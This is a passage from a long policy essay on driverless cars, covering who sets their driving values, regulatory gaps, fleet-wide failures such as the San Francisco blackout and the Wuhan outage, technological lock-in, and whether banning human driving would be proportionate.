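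Waymo's published injury rate didn't rise in the months that followed, so the new style probably hasn't made the cars much more dangerous. But that rate doesn't include frights like Schreiber's. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a car cuts in front of a slower one. The maneuver may be objectively safe, but the people in the slower car may feel in danger. An injury count could even improve because cars had become so pushy that older people stopped crossing a street.

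Ludwick also gave an example of two rules in conflict. A driver shouldn't cross a double yellow line, but shouldn't obstruct traffic either. People stuck behind a stopped delivery truck usually cross the line, and Waymo's cars now do too. That is sensible, and most of the public would probably agree. But Waymo made the choice for its whole fleet, and many San Franciscans learned about the broader change in driving style by watching the cars.

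### Can a poll settle it?

A company could ask the public what it wants. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) did this on a very large scale, though for rarer and grimmer choices. Its website showed visitors a driverless car about to crash and asked which of two groups it should spare. For example, staying on course might kill three elderly people crossing against the signal, while swerving would kill the three people in the car. Each session had 13 such dilemmas. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

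More than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions. They most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. On average, participants were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. Countries fell into three broad clusters, which the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern one, which includes most of Latin America. People in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare pedestrians crossing illegally.

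The results are hard to turn into software. Visitors chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries, and the scenarios assumed that the car knew exactly who would die. The preference for pedestrians over passengers bears most directly on how a manufacturer spreads risk, but it was too weak to offer much guidance. The strong preference for the young also conflicts with the 2017 rules of Germany's ethics commission, which forbid distinctions based on personal features such as age.

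The philosopher John Harris objected to the whole method in a 2019 talk, published as the University of Oxford's *The moral status of so-called moral machines*. He argues that a preference about a moral subject isn't yet a moral judgment, because a judgment requires weighing reasons. The website's visitors only had to click, whereas jurors have to hear evidence from both sides and deliberate before deciding a person's fate. Harris compares the method to finding out whether the world is flat by asking people what shape they would prefer. He adds that societies already have a better record of public morality in their laws, which courts and legislatures have refined over centuries. English courts, for instance, have refused to accept necessity as a defense to murder since the 1884 case of two shipwrecked sailors who killed and ate a cabin boy.

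Harris thinks the choice between the passengers and the elderly pedestrians is easy. He would have the car hit the barrier, because its passengers have air bags and crumple zones and the pedestrians have no such protection. He proposes a rule that driverless cars should always risk themselves and their occupants before they choose among bystanders.

Harris is right that a majority can be wrong, though Awad and colleagues had warned policymakers not to treat their data as the final word. His criticism doesn't refute their main practical point, that people won't buy or tolerate cars programmed with priorities they reject. Harris admits that few people would want to ride in a car that followed his rule, and seems content with that. Under a replacement rule, those people would have to ride in one anyway. Lawmakers would then be responsible for how the car ranked its passengers against everyone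 else, even if they had left the decision to engineers.

His rule also gives little help with most choices a car makes, such as how closely to pass a cyclist or how fast to drive past a school. No one is about to die in these situations, but small differences in risk add up over millions of trips.

### Written rules for unusual situations

Governments can decide some of these questions in advance. Tsipursky (2026) argues in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* that safety tests should cover what a car does when normal traffic rules no longer apply, such as when an ambulance needs it to clear an intersection or a police officer waves traffic through a red light. Under this proposal, a manufacturer would have to identify such situations and demonstrate what its car does in each, including when the system is unsure. Remote helpers would have defined powers and leave a record of what they did. Cities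 and the public would get a plain-language "safety contract" describing how the cars behave around cyclists, school buses, blocked lanes and emergency crews.

Regulators have evidence that companies' own choices about what to improve aren't enough. In July 2026, NHTSA warned developers about a pattern of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" and gave companies until the end of the month to explain how they would fix the problem. Axios' *Future of Mobility* reported that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews can face fines or jail, but that it was unclear how NHTSA would punish a company. Texas is adding requirements for licensing and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

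Written rules could also settle ordinary conflicts, such as whether to cross a double yellow line. A legislature could say that a driverless car may cross the line to pass a stopped vehicle if it can see that the oncoming lane is clear for a stated distance. Waymo would still have to build a car that could do this, but it would no longer decide whether the car should. Suryana and Rahmani (2025) warn in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* that rigid rules handle competing considerations badly. Rules also can't anticipate everything, so Tsipursky's demand for a tested default is useful. The default would determine what the car does when no specific rule applies.

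### Are human drivers' values any better?

A defender of replacement can say that all this holds driving machines to a standard that nobody applies to people. Human drivers also trade other people's safety for their own convenience, and they rarely explain how. One San Francisco resident told Bindley that she makes rolling stops herself, but "only" when it's safe. Other drivers, including drunk ones, judge for themselves what is safe. No legislature approved these habits, and police see only a few of them.

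The Tesla recall supports this reply. Tesla had written down the conditions for a rolling stop, so regulators and the public could read them and object. Few people who roll through stop signs could describe the habit so precisely. Lawmakers who want cars to give cyclists five feet of room are also much more likely to get it from an automated fleet than from human drivers.

The reply holds only if people outside the company can find out the car's values. They could in Tesla's case because the conditions were a short list. A neural network contains millions of numbers that engineers adjust through training, and no labels show which of them affect how long the car waits for pedestrians. The network may learn to pass cyclists closely because the human drivers in its training examples did so, even though no one at the company chose a distance.

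Outsiders can still inspect a learned system's behavior. Suryana and Rahmani propose expressing reasons such as obeying the law or saving time as mathematical functions, then scoring each path the car might take against them. The method runs on top of existing planning software. In an overtaking scenario, it showed how legality, efficiency and comfort conflicted. A regulator might also use logs from a million encounters with cyclists to compare how much room the cars left before and after an update. Nobody can study human drivers that thoroughly, so a learned system can be easier to examine than a person even if its inner workings are obscure.

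Such an inspection needs data, however. NACTO, an association of North American city transportation officials, warns that robotaxi companies are unlikely to give cities the data they need unless formally required to. Somebody also has to decide what the results should be, because a score can show that a new version saves passengers time by leaving cyclists less room, but not whether that is acceptable.

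### Who approves the choices now?

In the United States, responsibility for this decision is badly divided. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) explains that the federal government traditionally sets safety standards for vehicles, states license drivers, and local governments regulate the use of roads. When the vehicle is also the driver, how it behaves at a crosswalk could fall under any of them. Bode's *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (2026) points out that manufacturers certify their own compliance with federal standards. NHTSA is still developing the first performance standards for automated vehicles. It can force a company to withdraw a dangerous design, but Tesla's rolling-stop feature had been in use for 15 months before the recall.

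States and cities may soon have less say. A House committee has approved a bill that would override much state regulation of automated driving, according to Vital City, a New York policy journal. National rules could help, since a car shouldn't have to behave differently in every state. But if Congress removes local rules before NHTSA has written standards for how the cars should behave around other people, companies will make more of these decisions.

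Germany has gone further and already allows robotaxis in principle through an approval procedure, as *Robotaxis in Deutschland* explains (Kizilirmak, 2026). Since 2021, its road traffic law has also barred driverless cars from weighing lives by personal characteristics when a crash is unavoidable. This rule settles one of the Moral Machine's questions roughly as Harris would want, but it doesn't determine how assertive a taxi may be at a crosswalk in routine driving.

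Premise 1 is therefore true only in a weaker form. Engineers can quickly change how a whole fleet drives, but whether the driving gets better depends on what they are trying to achieve and who can stop them. Tesla added the rolling stop to its cars through a software update and removed it the same way. A company under pressure to shorten its trips could make its cars a little more aggressive every few months while its injury rate stayed low. If one supplier's software drove most of the country's cars, pedestrians would meet the same behavior at nearly every crosswalk. Human drivers' bad habits are hard to correct, but no company can make them all drive more aggressively overnight.

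## What could go wrong if everyone depends on one system?

A company can correct a fault in thousands of cars within weeks because they all run the same software, but this also means they all share any fault that nobody has found yet. Such a fault could make many cars fail at once, which is called a correlated failure. A rule replacing human drivers with machines would make these failures more serious, since people couldn't drive themselves while the machines were out of service. The rule could also make today's machines hard to replace with better ones, slowing the improvement that was the reason for adopting it.

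### One system or five

Suppose one system drives all of a region's million cars and has a 1 percent chance each year of a fault that stops them all. Or suppose five independent systems each drive 200,000 cars, and each has the same 1 percent chance of a fault.

| | One system | Five independent systems |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of cars stopped per year | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that at least one fleet stops in a year | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 20 |
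| Chance that every fleet stops in the same year | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 billion |

The harm usually grows faster than the number of cars that stop. When a fifth of the cars stop, the others can pick up some of the stranded passengers. When they all stop, there are no spare cars, and people can't get to a hospital or away from a wildfire. If each stopped car only delayed its passenger by an hour, dividing the cars among five systems would be no better than running them all on one. But if the harm grows with the square of the share of traffic that stops, five systems cause about a fifth as much expected harm as one.

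Stopped cars also block cars that still work. If 200,000 cars stopped in traffic lanes are enough to jam the region, it will jam about once in 20 years with five systems and about once in 100 years with one. Several suppliers therefore protect people better against losing transport than against blocked roads. To keep the roads clear, each car has to be able to pull over by itself.

The figure of 1 in 10 billion is also correct only if the five systems share nothing important. In practice, five companies might buy maps from one firm and chips from another, and send their data over the same mobile network. If a shared network had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of failing in a way that stopped every car, a complete stoppage would be about ten million times more likely than if the systems were independent, though still ten times less likely than with one system. Carmakers have had this problem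 with ordinary parts. Many competing brands bought air-bag inflators from Takata, a Japanese supplier, and had to recall about 67 million air bags in the United States because the inflators could explode.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that they can go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But from about 5 p.m., the cars sent requests faster than the staff could answer them, and some waited at intersections. Waymo suspended the service about an hour later.

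In a January filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area that afternoon and evening. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96 percent of these ended when the car drove on by itself. Some of the stops were due to ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts 63 cases in which somebody had to retrieve a car. (It also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this must be the number of stops, because Waymo had only 829 cars there.)

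According to SFCTA, Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes during the event and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. Gioino (2026) reported in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* that Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, complained that police and firefighters were becoming "default roadside assistance" for the cars. The city's account makes it hard to accept Waymo's claim to the regulator that the event raised no safety issue for the current rulemaking to address.

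A small remote staff can usually help a large fleet because cars run into trouble at different times. Suppose 800 cars each request help once per hour of driving, and each answer takes a minute. About 13 workers are busy at any moment, so a staff of 20 is enough. If a power cut makes each car request help every six minutes of driving, those 20 workers can give only 1,200 answers an hour, or one per car every 40 minutes. Each car then drives for six minutes and waits for 34. Waymo refused to tell the city's supervisors how many cars it has per remote worker, so these numbers are invented, but they show how a power cut can leave most of a fleet waiting even though no car is broken.

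Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when it had few cars. It has since added an alarm for sudden rises in requests, and its staff can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. These changes illustrate premise 1 of the argument from improvement, and Waymo's cars will probably handle the next power cut better. But the next emergency may be different. An expert quoted in Fortune (2025) asked, "What if this had been an earthquake?" and expected that thousands of robotaxis would then block the roads.

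The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that if the power cut had taken down all wireless communication, the cars could not have received any help. The power cut did knock out some mobile service, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Smith also questions whether a car that stops in a traffic lane to wait for help is a Level 4 vehicle, which should be able to reach safety without assistance. Tesla's robotaxis in the city still had human drivers aboard, and Elon Musk said the power cut hadn't affected them, according to Smart Cities Dive.

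### Wuhan and the closed freeways

Another mass stoppage followed three months later in Wuhan, China. At 8:57 p.m. on March 31, 2026, police began receiving reports of driverless taxis blocking the roads, according to Caixin Global (2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu. At least 100 had stopped, a traffic officer said in a video cited by Reuters (2026), and some passengers sat on elevated roads for up to two hours. Police reported no injuries, although Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* mentions videos of other cars hitting the stopped ones from behind.

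The Chinese news portal 凤凰网, in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud servers. Each car responded by stopping where it was, as its safety rules required. Stopping may be sensible for one car on a quiet street, but a hundred cars stopping on the main ring roads created a new danger. Baidu had not published the cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

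Wuhan had no Apollo Go service for four months, and in August the cars returned only to some outlying districts. The city coped because it still had human drivers. Having several companies also helped elsewhere in China, where Pony AI and WeRide kept their services running. But regulators stopped issuing new permits to any company (The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, 2026) and began again only in July (San Vicente, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, 2026). So a government that loses confidence in one system may restrict all five, even when they are technically independent.

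Sometimes the company itself stops the fleet. Waymo returned to freeways in late July after the construction-zone recall, but on November 5 three of its cars entered a closed section of U.S. Route 101. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt. On November 11, California's DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" and banned it (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips everywhere it offered them, in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). A week later, it paused its whole Bay Area service during a flood (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*).

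These pauses were cautious, and they caused little disruption because passengers could drive themselves or call an ordinary taxi. If Waymo's software had driven every American car, the same decision would have closed the country's freeways to passengers and freight, and officials would have hesitated to make it.

### Attacks on the fleet

The arithmetic for five systems doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker can choose the target and the time. Someone who wanted to stop a city's traffic could attack all five fleets, or the network they share, during a storm. Police blamed the Wuhan stoppage on a system failure, and the San Francisco stoppage began with a fire, so neither can be used to estimate how likely an attack is.

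In 2015 two security researchers took control of a Jeep through its mobile connection, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles with the same weakness. Attackers could also get in through software updates. In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds, which up to 18,000 customers installed. People can also misuse a driverless fleet without hacking it. A San Francisco prankster arranged for 50 Waymos to be ordered to the same street.

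A bad update can do similar damage without an attacker. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the file in under 80 minutes, but many computers could no longer start, so technicians had to repair them by hand. An update that left cars unable to start would be just as hard to reverse remotely.

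A ban on driverless cars wouldn't remove the risk of hacking, since the hacked Jeep was an ordinary car with a driver. Modern human-driven cars also receive updates and connect to mobile networks. A rule replacing human drivers with machines would change how many cars one successful attack could reach, and whether enough older, unconnected cars would be left to keep a city running.

### The faults that human drivers share

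Human drivers also fail together. Ice, fog and sun glare affect everyone on the same road. Drinking rises on the same holidays, and smartphones distracted drivers all over the world within a few years of going on sale. The rise in American road deaths in 2020 and 2021 was probably another shared failure.

Evacuations also go wrong with people at the wheel. When Hurricane Rita approached Texas in 2005, so many drivers left the Houston area at once that traffic stood still for hours in extreme heat. Most of the storm-related deaths in Texas happened during the evacuation. Coordinated self-driving cars might have left in waves and used both sides of the highway. A fair comparison therefore has to include the machines' ability to coordinate as well as their shared faults.

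Human drivers' mistakes can be correlated, but they are rarely identical. On an icy morning, some drivers slow down, some stay home and some crash. Human driving has never stopped across a country because of an error in one file.

### How a country could get stuck

Lock-in develops more slowly than a fleet-wide fault and may do more harm. It occurs when a choice becomes too hard to reverse, even after something better appears. The economist W. Brian Arthur explained how markets can become locked in in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In one of his examples, technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten people who adopt it. Technology B starts at 4 but gains 3 for every ten adopters. With 30 adopters each, the two would be equally good, and with 100, A would be worth 20 and B 34. But the first user chooses A, which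 makes A more attractive to the next user, so nobody ever chooses B.

System A is safer now, but system B is improving faster, so the argument from improvement favors B. Yet a rule that replaced human drivers as soon as one system passed a safety test would guarantee customers to A, and B might never drive enough miles to overtake it.

Economists call an outcome path dependent when it depends on what people happened to choose early on. The best-known example is from Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Typists learned the QWERTY keyboard because offices had it, and offices bought it because typists knew it, so David argued that it survived although a faster layout existed. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for the faster layout was poor. Their objection suggests that a technology can last for a century simply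 because nothing is much better. Dependence on driving machines does harm only if something better comes along, or if the machines get worse and people can't stop using them.

Driving has more connected parts than typing does. Once nobody drives, a city can remove its signs and signals and narrow its lanes, and manufacturers can leave out the steering wheel. Each change saves money but makes it more expensive to bring human drivers back.

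People would also lose the skill of driving. If people drive from 17 to 80 and nobody new learns after a ban, 20 years later about a third of people of driving age will never have driven, and the rest will be out of practice. Evidence from pilots is fairly reassuring about the physical part of the skill. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that most could still control the aircraft by hand, but had more trouble keeping track of where they were and working out what to do next. However, these pilots had flown regularly, and someone who hasn't driven for 20 years would be worse off. People who had never driven would start with a beginner's high crash risk.

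The worry about losing driving skill is more convincing than Dakota Digital Academy's broader claim that people who leave enough decisions to machines may lose the ability to decide for themselves. Passengers have let bus drivers choose the route for a century, so there is little reason to expect self-driving cars to have that broader effect.

Governments can reverse some kinds of lock-in by making everybody switch together. In September 1967, Sweden moved its traffic from the left to the right overnight, twelve years after 83 percent of voters had rejected the change. But Sweden's drivers already knew how to drive, whereas a country returning to human driving would have to train most of its drivers first.

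### When everyone chooses the best supplier

A country could end up with one system even if no law named a supplier, because buyers, insurers and city governments would have good reason to pick the safest one. That system's fleet would then drive the most miles and meet the most unusual situations, and the company could spend more on engineers. The diminishing returns Templeton describes would limit this advantage. After the leader had driven a few billion miles, a competitor with half as many would be missing little, but it would have to stay in business long enough to drive that far.

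Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021) that sharing the best tool can leave a group worse off even when the tool never breaks down. In their model, two firms take turns hiring from the same candidates. Each firm uses either its own human evaluator or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either person. They proved that the two firms together can make worse hires with the algorithm than if both had relied on people, even though each firm does better by using it, whatever the other firm does.

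In one model of error, two firms hire from the same three candidates. A human evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 61 percent of the time. If each firm uses a different human evaluator, one of them hires the best candidate in 88.4 percent of cases. If both use the algorithm, this falls to 87.7 percent, because when the algorithm underrates the best candidate, it does so for both firms, whereas a second person may recognize the best candidate when the first does not.

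Cars don't compete for candidates, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. But traffic also depends on drivers making independent judgments. If one driver wrongly expects a cyclist to turn, a driver coming the other way often sees the problem and brakes. Two cars with the same software might make the same wrong prediction. However, the loss in the hiring example is under one percentage point, and a much more accurate algorithm would outweigh it. If the leading system were far safer than its rivals, shared mistakes would be a weak reason to avoid it.

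### Who would teach the machines?

The closest parallel to a replacement rule is in medicine. In *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) expect machine diagnosis to become demonstrably better than human diagnosis. Malpractice law requires doctors to meet the accepted standard of care, so a doctor who ignored the better machine could lose a lawsuit. Hospitals would therefore use the machine and eventually see little reason to pay a specialist as well. Demand for specialists such as radiologists "could shrink to near zero", and medical students would choose other fields.

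The machines first learned from diagnoses that human doctors made and checked. Once nearly all new records come from machines, later systems learn mostly from earlier ones, and few people can still recognize a mistake. A legal duty meant to improve care could therefore make it worse. Froomkin and colleagues suggest changing the law so that doctors keep a meaningful part in diagnosis. Equitable Growth, an American research organization, replied that the danger is still far off because human doctors decide afterward whether a diagnosis was right.

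Driving is less vulnerable than medicine in one way, because a collision is obvious without an expert, while a wrong diagnosis can go unnoticed for years. Machines can therefore keep learning from collisions even when no humans drive. But they also learn from human examples and rely on human judgment in situations without a collision, such as whether to obey a police officer's gesture or how to get around a fallen tree. Waymo's remote workers can advise a car in an unclear situation partly because they have driven themselves, and in a country without human drivers the company would have to teach them that judgment.

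Regulators would also lose the human benchmark. Today they can compare Waymo with people who drive on the same streets in the same year. After a ban, the human figures would become outdated. If human drivers using assistance technology would have become 3 percent safer each year, their crash rate would have been 37 percent lower after 15 years, but regulators would still be comparing machines with the old rate. A machine that never improved could compare well with that rate for decades. Regulators could compare several systems with one another, but with a single supplier they would have no current benchmark.

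### Safeguards and what they cost

A replacement rule could limit each supplier's share of the traffic, for example to a fifth of the miles in any region, but some people would then have to ride in less safe cars. Suppose that the best system causes 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles and four others each cause 0.3. If the best one drove all 3.3 trillion American miles, about 6,600 people would die each year. If all five shared the driving equally, about 9,240 would. Those 2,640 additional deaths are a lot to accept to avoid a 1 percent yearly chance of a complete stoppage. Counting only deaths, the stoppage would have to kill about 264,000 people to justify the limit. If the other four systems each caused 0.21 deaths instead, the additional deaths would drop to 264, and the limit would be much easier to defend.

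Competition could also make up for the initial loss of safety by keeping improvement going. If the five systems in the first example became 5 percent safer each year while a sole supplier stayed at 0.2, the five would on average be safer than the sole supplier's system within seven years. So lawmakers persuaded by machines' ability to improve have a particular reason to want several suppliers, even if one is ahead.

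A cheaper safeguard would be a law requiring companies to try each update on a small part of their fleet before sending it to the rest, as good companies already do. CrowdStrike sent its faulty file to all its customers at once and promised afterward to stagger such releases. Staging would delay updates that correct dangerous faults, so the law would need an exception for emergencies. It also can't catch a weakness that appears only in rare conditions. Waymo's confirmation requests had worked well for years, including in smaller power cuts, before they jammed traffic in San Francisco.

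Common safety standards can deal with some of those conditions. China's draft mandatory national standard would require a car that loses its connection or its remote helpers to handle the situation with its own software, according to 凤凰网. Smith has spent four years trying to get the SAE standard to include a minimum requirement for the state a car must reach when it can't continue. He and the legal scholar Matt Wansley also want emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and mass dependence on driverless cars.

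Meeting such standards takes engineering time and money. In the hypothetical power cut, a company that relied on its staff would need about 133 remote workers to keep 800 cars moving, ten times as many as on a normal day. A badly written standard can also cause the correlated failures it should prevent. If it requires every car to stop in its lane when its software is uncertain, cars running five independent systems will all block the road in the same emergency. It is safer for the law to require a result, such as leaving the traffic lane within a minute, and to let each company choose its own method.

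A reserve of human drivers would protect against failures that nobody foresaw. The state could license a million people, about one American in 340, and pay them to practice for 50 hours a year. At $25 an hour, that would cost $1.25 billion a year. If each drove 1,500 miles a year at today's average death rate, their practice would cause about 18 deaths a year. Machines with a fifth of that death rate would cause about 4 over the same distance. The reservists' driving would also give regulators a current human benchmark, but it would overstate how safely people usually drive, since reservists would be trained and sober. A million drivers could keep ambulances, food deliveries and evacuation buses running, but they couldn't replace private cars. They would also need vehicles with steering wheels and roads with signs people can read, which would use up part of the savings from rebuilding the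 roads for machines.

Finally, the rule could expire after a fixed period, perhaps ten years, unless lawmakers renewed it on new evidence. Manufacturers and cities would dislike the uncertainty and might invest less. How much an expiry date protects people depends on the kind of rule. Ten years into a ban on selling human-driven cars, many older cars would still be on the road and most adults could still drive, so lawmakers could let the ban lapse without much trouble. After 30 years of a ban on driving, few people would know how to drive, even if the law expired and made it legal again.

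## Is a ban the least restrictive way to get the benefit?

An expiry date would limit how long a ban kept people from driving, but a milder law might save most of the same lives without stopping them at all. Courts in Germany, Canada and many other countries look for milder options when they apply a proportionality test. They ask whether a law has a legitimate aim, whether it would help, whether something less restrictive would work as well, and whether the benefit is worth what people lose. Once machines are much safer than human drivers, a ban on human driving easily passes the first two parts of this test. The last two are harder, because they depend on what else lawmakers could do and how much people would lose.

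### What people would lose

In *Autonomous Driving* (2017), the legal scholar von Ungern-Sternberg thought it very likely that governments would one day outlaw human driving altogether, and saw excluding "fervent" drivers as a drawback. People who can afford a day at a race track could still drive for pleasure there, but that is a poor substitute for driving home along the coast.

People who drive also decide where to go without asking a company. A robotaxi goes only where its operator's map and rules allow, and it records the trip. *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (Jefferson, 2026) reports that police in San Mateo, California, detained two teenagers in July 2026 after a Waymo's sensors flagged a safety concern. Today a passenger who dislikes this can drive instead, which a ban would prevent. Human-driven cars are becoming less private too. *US may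 scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars* (Popa, 2026) reports that the European Union now requires a camera that watches the driver. Lawmakers could reduce the loss of privacy by limiting what companies record and keep.

Machines give more freedom to people who can't drive, among whom von Ungern-Sternberg mentions children, older people and people with disabilities. In Streetsblog Empire State's *Bill Watch*, Rodney Stanford, who leads an association of blind New Yorkers, says that rideshare drivers sometimes refuse riders with service dogs. But a government can help these riders by allowing driverless taxis, without banning human drivers. A ban would add only safer streets and perhaps lower fares for them. It would harm people who live where the machines can't handle the roads, and people who rely on an old car because they can't afford anything else.

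A ban would also put many people out of work, although just allowing driverless cars might eventually eliminate most of those jobs. David Alexis, a former ride-hailing driver, complained to City & State (2026) that nobody in New York was discussing training or support for displaced drivers.

### A right to drive, or a need to travel?

If people had a right to drive, lawmakers would need an especially strong reason to take it away. In *Will Autonomous Vehicles Eliminate a Right to Drive?*, Kranak (2020) tries to derive such a right from less disputed ones, such as freedom of movement, but fails. One difficulty is that a passenger can move as freely as a driver if the car goes to the same places. Kranak has more success arguing from consequences, considering both the harm drivers do to others and the case for protecting drivers from themselves. But a right based on consequences is less secure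 than freedom of movement, because it could disappear if the consequences changed.

American courts have also been reluctant to recognize a right to drive. In *Miller v. Reed* (1999), a federal appeals court rejected a man's claim that California had violated his right to travel by refusing to renew his license because he wouldn't give his Social Security number. The court reasoned that he could still travel by other means. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), though, the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend the license of a clergyman who drove to serve three rural communities after he was in a crash without first holding a hearing on whether he might be liable. The Court recognized that a license can be essential to a person's livelihood.

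Neither case was about a general ban, but together they suggest that American law protects the need to travel more than driving itself. A ban would therefore be easier to defend in central Phoenix, where a robotaxi can make the same trip, than in a farming county with no robotaxis.

Ratoff argues from the Harm Principle, under which the state must justify any restriction, so he doesn't need to establish a specific right to drive. Readers who reject his conclusion can still accept that the state must give a reason for taking away something people value. Dakota Digital Academy goes further, calling a duty to buy and use a self-driving car an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence.

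### Müller and Gogoll's case for a ban

Philosophers have long used driving as the standard example of a risk that people may impose on one another. Bhargava and Berkey observe that most would reject a theory of risk if it implied that driving was wrong. In *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, Müller and Gogoll (2020) examine why the risk seems acceptable. One explanation is that a single drive is so unlikely to hurt anyone that the risk falls below the threshold at which it counts. Ratoff's defense of driving for pleasure relies on such a threshold.

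Müller and Gogoll reject this explanation with a thought experiment about a hand grenade. In a similar case, a man juggles a live grenade in a park for fun, with the same chance of killing a passerby as a drive across town. Few people would let him continue just because the chance was small. Müller and Gogoll conclude from their own example that the risk in traffic isn't negligible, and that people don't accept risks of this size without some form of compensation.

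In return for putting up with other people's driving, people get to travel by car themselves. Müller and Gogoll note that countries balance safety and convenience differently but usually forbid needlessly risky behavior, such as drunk driving or reckless speeding. If a much safer machine can provide the same transport, the people endangered by a human driver get nothing in return for the extra risk. Müller and Gogoll argue that once autonomous cars are significantly safer, morality requires a ban on manually driven cars in regular traffic.

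The grenade example may be misleading, because nobody else in the park wants to juggle grenades. Drivers might accept some extra risk from one another in exchange for the freedom to drive, just as members of an archery club accept a small risk so that they can all shoot. But that bargain covers only people who want to drive. A ban's supporters can fairly object that a child on a bicycle bears the risk but can't use the freedom.

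Müller and Gogoll expect car enthusiasts to resist a ban, and they end by proposing a way to reconcile it with people's fondness for driving. Their ban covers only regular traffic, so people could still drive elsewhere, much as Webber would give hobbyists designated spaces. Alternatively, a person could steer while software blocks any dangerous move. This would preserve some of the pleasure of driving on ordinary roads, and it might be nearly as safe as a ban if the software could reliably prevent the driver's mistakes. Enthusiasts might not count it as driving, though, and software that good could probably drive the car by itself.

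### Piper's alternative

Kelsey Piper, writing in The Argument in 2025, is as enthusiastic about self-driving cars as the defenders of a ban, but she wants good drivers to keep the freedom to drive. She would be much stricter with dangerous ones. Courts sometimes hesitate to take a license from a repeat drunk or reckless driver who needs a car to get to work, buy groceries or look after children. Officials are similarly lenient with elderly people who are no longer safe at the wheel. If these people could ride in driverless cars, losing a license would be much less of a hardship, and the concern about livelihoods in *Bell v. Burson* would carry less weight.

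In The Argument's September 2025 poll, more Americans wanted to ban self-driving cars locally (41 percent) than to allow them (28 percent), so most were far from wanting a ban on human driving. No group had a majority for allowing the cars, and older people were especially opposed. Support was higher in the West, where more people had seen the cars in use. Opponents mostly cited safety and trust, so Piper hopes crash data will persuade some of them.

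Piper also wants to reassure people who fear that once a government permits the machines, it will soon require them. She can't bind future legislatures, and the fear has some basis, since Sparrow and Howard want to ban human driving as soon as the machines are safe enough to sell. If one state banned human driving, voters elsewhere might become less willing to allow even a small fleet.

### How much of the benefit milder laws would bring

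The earlier example of a hundred drivers shows what stricter licensing could achieve. Ninety of them cause 0.7 deaths per 100 million miles, and the other ten cause 5.7. Suppose a machine causes 0.24, a fifth of the human average, and sixty of the ninety careful drivers would choose it without any law. The yearly figures assume 3.3 trillion miles of driving.

| Policy | Deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths per year | Drivers stopped against their will |
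|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone drives | 1.20 | 39,600 | 0 |
| The ten most dangerous lose their licenses | 0.65 | 21,600 | 10 |
| The same, and sixty others switch by choice | 0.38 | 12,500 | 10 |
| Nobody may drive | 0.24 | 7,900 | 40 |

Taking away ten licenses achieves 57 percent of the ban's benefit, and voluntary switching raises that to 86 percent. The ban would still save about 4,600 more lives a year, so in this example the milder policy doesn't work as well. But to save those lives, the ban would have to keep another 30 percent of drivers, or about 70 million Americans, from driving. That is one life saved a year for every 15,000 careful people who lose the freedom to drive. Reasonable people will disagree about whether that is worth it, and the answer could change if more drivers switched voluntarily.

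If the authorities identified only five of the ten worst drivers and nobody switched by choice, licensing would bring 28 percent of the benefit. Even a modest measure can take a long time to start. In 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed making habitual speeders in New York City install speed limiters, according to Streetsblog Empire State. At the end of October, officials still didn't know when the program would begin.

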